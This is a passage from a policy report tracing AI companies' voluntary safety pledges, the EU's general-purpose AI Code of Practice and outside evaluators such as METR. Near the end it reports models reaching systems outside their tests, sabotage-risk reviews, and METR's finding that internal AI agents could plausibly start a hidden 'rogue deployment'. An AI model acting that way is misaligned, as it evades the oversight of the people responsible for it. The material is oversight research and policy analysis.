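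Chinese firms made their own pledge in December 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, links to an article by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how the Chinese commitments mirror those made in Seoul. The article's title names DeepSeek, which never joined the Seoul list, so the domestic pledge included an important developer that the British and Korean governments had not signed up.

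### Who published a framework

The deadline for the Seoul pledge was 10 February 2025, according to The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies. METR's index from early that year lists eleven frameworks, ten from the sixteen original signatories and one from Magic. The index doesn't give publication dates, so some of the eleven may have been late, and xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia's framework brought the total to twelve, which was METR's count in both March and December 2025.

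Ten of the sixteen founders had therefore published a framework, as had two of the four late joiners. Four companies are too few to show that late joiners are less reliable, since one more framework would have given them a higher publication rate than the founders.

Location made a much larger difference. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese companies had. A later version of METR's index also lists Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute among the companies without one. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for on-device AI. American companies may have done better simply because more of them train the most capable models and face questions about their frameworks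 from campaigners, journalists and customers.

Some companies published a framework without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen founders, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component, although METR lists both companies as having published frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group considered every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

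The White House pledge had no deadline and no way to verify compliance. Wang and colleagues later tried to check compliance by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looking for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had done what it promised by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Earlier signatories tended to score higher. Scores for protecting model weights were especially low, averaging 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven were two of the seven July signatories, Inflection and Meta, and all nine companies that signed later.

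This is weaker evidence of broken promises than it looks, because the study counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reasons not to describe publicly how it guards its weights. Apple had also been a signatory for only five months. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments made little sense for the companies that made them, such as when a firm that hardly develops models promised to protect model weights. They recommend writing separate commitments for different parts of the industry and requiring each company to report on what it has done, perhaps six months after signing.

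### Whether a wider circle meant weaker promises

The wording of the pledges did not weaken as more companies signed, even though it had to suit the least willing of them. The September 2023 wording went further than July's, and the Seoul commitments, with twice as many companies as the first White House round, added thresholds and a promise to stop.

METR checked each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The six frameworks from companies that signed in July 2023 contain 53 of a possible 54 elements between them, and the other six contain 36. Cohere's has four, and Naver's and Nvidia's have five each. None of those three sets capability thresholds of the kind METR looked for, even though thresholds were central to the Seoul text.

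Cohere seems to have disagreed with the pledge's aim rather than neglected it. When the company signed, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry for turning to "the most pressing concerns", which he said included disinformation, data security and bias. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code instead of catastrophes. These may well be the risks created by a company that sells modest models to businesses. But readers who see Cohere and Anthropic on the same list about severe risks could easily assume that they had promised the same thing.

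G42 was a newcomer, but its framework has all nine elements, more than Amazon's. METR's count records only whether each element is present, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most serious weakening came from companies that had taken part from the start. For more than two years, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 relies more on published risk reports and roadmaps for future safety work. METR's list of versions shows that Anthropic had revised the policy again by April, and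 it has since reached version 3.4.

The case for the change is that if a company stops while a rival with similar models carries on, the public still faces the danger, and the company that cared enough to stop has less influence over what happens next. An unconditional pledge that a company would abandon under pressure may also be worth less than a narrower one it would keep.

But the exception applies when the race is closest, which is also when a company has the strongest incentive to cut corners. It fails if every company adopts it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and neither has adequate safeguards. Each can point to the other as its reason to continue, so neither pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

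In July 2026, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They still ranked Anthropic first among the companies they assessed, with a C+, and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

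It is hard to say whether these changes broke the Seoul pledge. All four companies had agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but the pledge also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if it explains the change in public. A company can argue that rewriting its pause rule falls under this provision, while critics can answer that the promise to stop was the point of the pledge. No one has the authority to settle the dispute, because the pledge did not create a body to interpret it.

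The order of events also makes it hard to blame newcomers. The four companies had been in the group since July 2023, and they probably worried most about competing with one another. A late joiner such as Magic or MiniMax could hardly have forced Anthropic to give up a pause.

### The 2026 Accord

A much smaller group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Donald Trump, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.) All six companies are American. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as calling the signatories the leaders of "every major American lab". His description leaves out Amazon and Microsoft,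 which signed the first pledge in 2023 and have published frameworks for frontier models.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks in the two-page text:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
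2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The third layer is a gain for outsiders. In 2023 companies promised to have independent experts attack their models, while under the Accord someone independent judges the company's own controls. But none of the four layers requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. The findings go to the board, so an auditor could discover a serious failure and the public might never hear of it. The layers also lack a threshold at which a company must stop, which the Seoul pledge included. The Accord has only six signatories and is weaker on stopping than the Seoul pledge, which sixteen companies had signed. This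 is further evidence that the number of signatories does not determine the strength of a pledge.

The Accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump, who has resisted calls for new rules, described it as morally binding. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law at some point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that the text does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who ask very different questions and both claim to have complied. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

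Zuckerberg gave public confidence as the reason for the Accord. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), he wanted Americans and customers to know that the technology "works in the way that we intend", and he called the Accord a start rather than the only thing the companies would do. The timing suggests that the companies were also under pressure. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests, and the Accord's first layer addresses such incidents. But the president had shown little interest in legislation, so the companies probably had more to fear from customers, state governments and a future Congress than from the White House that hosted them. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had also gone further on their own by promising to let evaluators work inside the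 company.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign them. For instance, someone suing a small developer for negligence might argue that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor. The developer would then face a standard that six much larger companies had written without its involvement.

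The government has since added deadlines. On 3 December 2026, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX attended, whereas the September list had named xAI, another of Musk's companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended, all by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

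## The European Union's code of practice: a thousand participants and unequal access

Nobody had the authority to interpret or enforce the pledges that companies signed in Washington and Seoul. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gave the European Commission the authority to interpret and enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers, but it sets out those duties only in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. About 1,000 people took part in drafting it, but the companies it would cover had the closest contact with the drafters.

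### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Act divides providers, its word for developers that put a model on the European market, into two groups. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

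A model falls into the second group if its training takes at least 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is to estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

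EU product laws usually leave such detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies take years to write. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that legislators had no time to wait for standards because the duties would apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force. They chose a quicker process in which companies, independent experts and civil society would work out the practices together. The Code will probably apply only until the standards exist.

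A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final chapter on safety and security, caution that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

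### Who took part

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, first intended to draft the Code in private. CSIS attributes the change of plan to public and political pressure. If so, most participants were included because of a concession. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, pointed out that the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. He thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society was included and model providers got direct access.

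The AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and held the first plenary on 30 September. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, served as chairs and vice-chairs and did the drafting. They ran four working groups:

1. transparency and copyright;
2. identifying and assessing systemic risks;
3. technical measures to reduce those risks;
4. risk management and governance inside companies.

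The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Sources disagree about who took part. CSIS reports that individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the first plenary, industry 21% and model providers 4%. This leaves at most about 8% for everyone else, including civil society. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, which criticises the final Code, puts civil society at 11% and industry at nearly half. Civil society is a small minority in both counts, which may differ because one covers individuals at a single meeting and the other covers organisations over the whole process.

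### Plenary members and model providers

Every member of the plenary could send written comments on each draft, with two weeks to respond to the first and less than three to the third. On paper, a campaign group with one member of staff had the same right to be consulted as Google.

The meetings were less equal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, interviewed participants and examined companies' lobbying papers in the spring of 2025. Their joint report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, describes how ordinary members submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted for one another's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, so a concern that affected only a few participants had little chance of an answer, however serious it was. During the meetings, members could react with emojis but could not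 unmute themselves or write comments.

Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list, which also included European developers such as Mistral. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the two groups that the AI Office never circulated the minutes it had promised. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

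The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). It offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry (firms that build products on other companies' models) to additional workshops.

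A better defence of the workshops is that providers would have to carry out the measures, so the chairs needed to ask them what was feasible. Providers were only 4% of those present in the plenary and might not have had much chance to explain this there. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. But the same reasoning supports an early session with child-protection groups, who know things about abuse material that AI companies may not. It also doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until the text was nearly finished, or why other participants could not read the minutes.

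Providers may also have seen more of the final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which had lobbied for changes to the third draft. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in July. They asked why most providers had "reportedly received the full text" when Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes. They objected in particular to weaker provisions on public transparency and risk assessment.

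Another complaint was about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had paying members that included the largest American technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The two groups had consulted a professor of public management, who thought the ties could be a political problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

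Some participants doubted whether they should stay. Reporters Without Borders walked out. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that staying allowed the companies to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if civil society left.

### Risks to fundamental rights and children

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the argument over the drafts was about how these two parts of the definition relate to each other.

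In the first draft, the chairs asked participants how the Code should deal with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The second draft split risks into a compulsory list, which every provider of an advanced model had to assess, and an optional list of additional risks to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for it to be made optional, according to lobbying papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the optional list. The sequence suggests that the lobbying worked, although the chairs also had legal reasons for the change.

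Sixteen organisations and individuals objected to the third draft in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, the draft had reduced risks to fundamental rights, along with child abuse material and non-consensual images, to voluntary considerations in an appendix. The signatories added that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so discrimination would go unexamined if the provider left it off its list.

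The letter answers three arguments for the change, drawn largely from the chairs' published explanation. One was that the Code should be easy to adopt and therefore follow the safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited tried to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse content. Another was that such harms arise in finished products, so the firms that build those products should deal with them. The signatories replied that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have.

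The third argument was about the definition, which the chairs read as covering only risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation that required those capabilities to cause the risk. If an advanced model marked down job applications from women, the risk would not be systemic under the chairs' reading, because a much weaker model could do the same. Their critics would answer that thousands of employers might use products built on the advanced model, which would spread its bias much further. The opening words of the definition support the chairs. But if almost no risk to fundamental rights can meet their test, it is hard to see why legislators mentioned fundamental rights.

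Some of those legislators agreed with the critics. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

The final text is a compromise. Providers must start by compiling a list of possible risks from five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. They have to draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. Four risks are always on the list whatever the provider thinks:

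- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The letter's signatories had asked for the missing risks to be added to the list of types of systemic risk, and in a literal sense they got what they wanted. A provider must now consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic and do nothing more about it. It must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks, so the regulator can question its reasoning. The public sees at most a summary, which the provider publishes only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

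Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, said MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the references to manipulation and democratic processes but found them too vague to protect elections. The influence of the civil society letter is difficult to separate from that of the MEPs, who made much the same complaint and had more power over the Commission.

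The EU soon addressed child abuse material through other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after sexually explicit manipulated images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. It used the Digital Services Act because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from 2 December 2026, amendments to the AI Act ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit content. The same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more.

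### Independent external evaluation

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the first draft called for companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators. Technology companies resisted this, although a participant from a nonprofit said the companies had fought much harder over copyright.

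The requirement stayed in the final text. A signatory must test a model with systemic risk internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it before release. The evaluators cannot depend financially on the company. They should have enough time, and 20 business days is usually appropriate. They should also have suitable access, which may include a version of the model with few or no safeguards.

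A company can skip this step in two cases. The simpler one is when it looks for an evaluator and can't find one. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. A company that didn't want an evaluator might make an unattractive offer and wait for the call to expire, but it would have to justify itself to the AI Office in its report on the model.

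The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use it, a company has to show that:

1. the earlier model either was on the market before the Code's publication or has been through the full risk assessment;
2. the company knows enough about the earlier model and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable;
3. the new model creates no materially different ways for harm to happen;
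4. the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

Under the first condition, a company could avoid outside testing by comparing its new model with an old one that no outsider had tested either. The fourth condition limits this problem because a company releasing the most capable model in the world would struggle to meet it, and outside testing matters most for such models.

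Once a model is on sale, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It cannot take legal or technical action against them for what they find or publish if they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

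These terms give some evaluators the right to inspect and to publish, two levels above what civil society groups had while the Code was being written, but no right to block a release. The company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and then tells the AI Office whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

### What the Code asks of small companies

The computing threshold applies regardless of a company's size, so a start-up with 40 employees takes on the systemic-risk duties if it trains a model using more than 10^25 operations. The Act can also impose these duties on developers of models below the threshold if the models' capabilities or impact are equivalent. Most small developers will train nothing that large and have only the duties on documentation, copyright and training data, with further exemptions for some open-source models.

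Small and medium-sized companies above the threshold get simpler procedures:

| Task | Most signatories | Small and medium-sized signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on each model to the AI Office | Full detail | Less detail where size and capacity require it |
| Oversight of systemic risk | A board committee or independent body | One board member is enough |
| Checking the company's own risk management | An internal audit function or equivalent | A periodic assessment by the board |
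| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | The same, but the AI Office may provide support |

The code's relief for small companies is mostly in paperwork and management structure. They have to assess the same four risks as Google and find evaluators under the same conditions. A company that holds a public call for 20 working days and then gives the evaluator 20 more to test needs eight working weeks, whatever its size. These requirements are the same because the code regulates by risk, and a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. The AI Office can choose whether to help small companies, so they cannot count on its support.

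One exemption benefits companies that trail the leaders, whatever their size. A company does not have to follow the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Who signed

The companies' strongest source of influence was their freedom not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by how many large American companies supported it, which gave those companies leverage. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the Code would be "a joke" without those companies, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give providers "enough to get them to sign".

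Politics strengthened the companies' position. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that EU policy had shifted towards simpler rules and greater competitiveness since the Act's adoption. The American government also wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own power, because it could give the Code general validity by a legal act even if the largest companies refused to sign.

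The Commission's list has 21 full signatories. Eight of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also signed the Seoul pledge. The other 13, which include smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, had signed none of the earlier pledges. For most of these 13, the Code probably means commitments on transparency and copyright rather than on managing catastrophic risk.

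xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must demonstrate by other means that it follows the law on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed. It announced in February 2025 that it would refuse, five months before the final text existed, so its objection cannot have been to the final wording. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge is on the Commission's list.

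Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. Through it, smaller companies that sign can take part in ongoing debates about what the Code means, even if they missed the workshops where providers discussed the drafts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

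Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how a Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about systemic risks, which allows the office to evaluate a model directly. The office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, whereas under the Code the company chooses the evaluator. The company must give the panel members access, which may include source code, or face a fine.

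The panel has 60 members. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider. These outsiders can start an inquiry, but the Commission decides what to do about it. They have less power than the public-interest groups Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, which could have taken a company to court themselves.

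The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests.

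Days before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to start using them early and "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). President Trump was pushing the other way and had threatened the EU over a fine on Google under a different law.

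*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Civil society had gained a more permanent position. On 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs for the next two years, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the joint letter against the third draft.

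## Outside evaluators by invitation, 2022 to mid-2026

Companies that sign the European code must look for outside evaluators for their most capable models. A few companies had invited evaluators for years before anyone required it. These companies chose the evaluators, set the terms and could decide not to invite them again. By mid-2026, the evaluators saw far more than they had at the start and needed less permission to publish.

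### From ARC Evals to METR

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small American nonprofit, started a team called ARC Evals to test whether AI models could do dangerous things without human help. In March 2023 the team published its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, done with both companies' cooperation. That September it announced that it would leave the centre, and in December it became METR.

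METR's list of model evaluations has fourteen entries up to July 2026. METR worked with the developer on eleven of them, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR could test them without an invitation. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also joined METR in pilot risk assessments.

METR takes no payment for assessing companies and relies on donations. According to its fundraising page, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule seems to have been looser before. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would take money from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave two examples of conflicting incentives: these donations,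 and the free use of AI companies' models, sometimes for research unconnected with any evaluation. The stricter donation rule does not remove the second conflict, because a company that disliked a review could still hinder METR's other research by withdrawing access.

Access also limits what METR's staff can say. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions and learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a listener could then work out which models it can access. METR also tells its staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information. Companies would probably not trust METR without such rules, but the rules stop some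 of the people who know most about a company's risks from discussing them freely.

### Government institutes after Bletchley

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that testing the capabilities and risks of AI systems should be a key part of governing them. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do the testing, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively.

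The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to a study for RUSI, a London defence think tank (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The American institute tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, including searching for backdoors in AI systems from hostile countries.

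Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. In a few trials, the government institutes also saw internal documents and models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Their tests revealed safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Governments can also offer companies help in classified areas, which a nonprofit usually can't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that outside help is particularly useful in these areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. For example, a company cannot easily judge whether its model reveals nuclear secrets that its own staff are not cleared to know.

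But the institutes still depended on companies for access. The British institute, for example, could not properly test OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. They propose leaving most audits to private bodies, with governments accrediting the auditors and punishing negligent ones.

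### Checking the companies' own risk reports

In October 2025 METR began publishing reviews of companies' arguments in addition to tests of their models. It first released a summary of its review of the methods behind OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI had made public. Five days later it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

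METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, again with access to an unredacted version. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but thought several supporting claims were weak. Its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The third review, in May 2026, was the most critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research and development, which might speed up the creation of more powerful AI or of new weapons. Anthropic's models scored too well on most of its tests for the results to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

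The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

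METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while humans only set the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic therefore had to accept criticism only of its argument, not its conclusion, which tested the arrangement less than a finding that the model was dangerous would have.

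Anthropic had a general veto over the review's publication. It could also redact sensitive passages, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic used neither power. An unused veto is usually weak evidence of openness, because the public doesn't see the reviews that companies block. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants companies to give up the general veto in future.

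### What Anthropic did next

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In one version, METR judged the report as it stood. In the other, it assumed that Anthropic would make some corrections, most importantly by admitting that one employee had not directly answered. That would correct the count, but the survey's lowest answer would still cover everything from 0% to 50%, so METR kept that criticism in both versions.

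Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, on 14 August. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission, can ask for an outside review of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not done so and thought it should next time. Outside review had not yet become routine. METR's list, which runs to late September, does not include a review of the August report.

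### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR's largest project of this period involved four companies at once. It covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought.
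2. They also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval. After the companies saw the draft, METR made minor edits to correct errors or add information.

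The companies still had considerable control over the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers. A company could also withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out.

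METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It was reluctant to contest redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it did not consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

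METR's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could not have made the deployment robust against a serious effort to shut it down, but expected a robust one to become more plausible within months. The arrangement evidently let METR criticize the four companies as a group, but it was less useful to a customer or regulator who wanted to know which company was the least careful.

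METR also changed the timing of assessments. Evaluators had usually examined one model around its release, but a company's staff may use a model long before then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that reviewing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to assess the risks from this internal use. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

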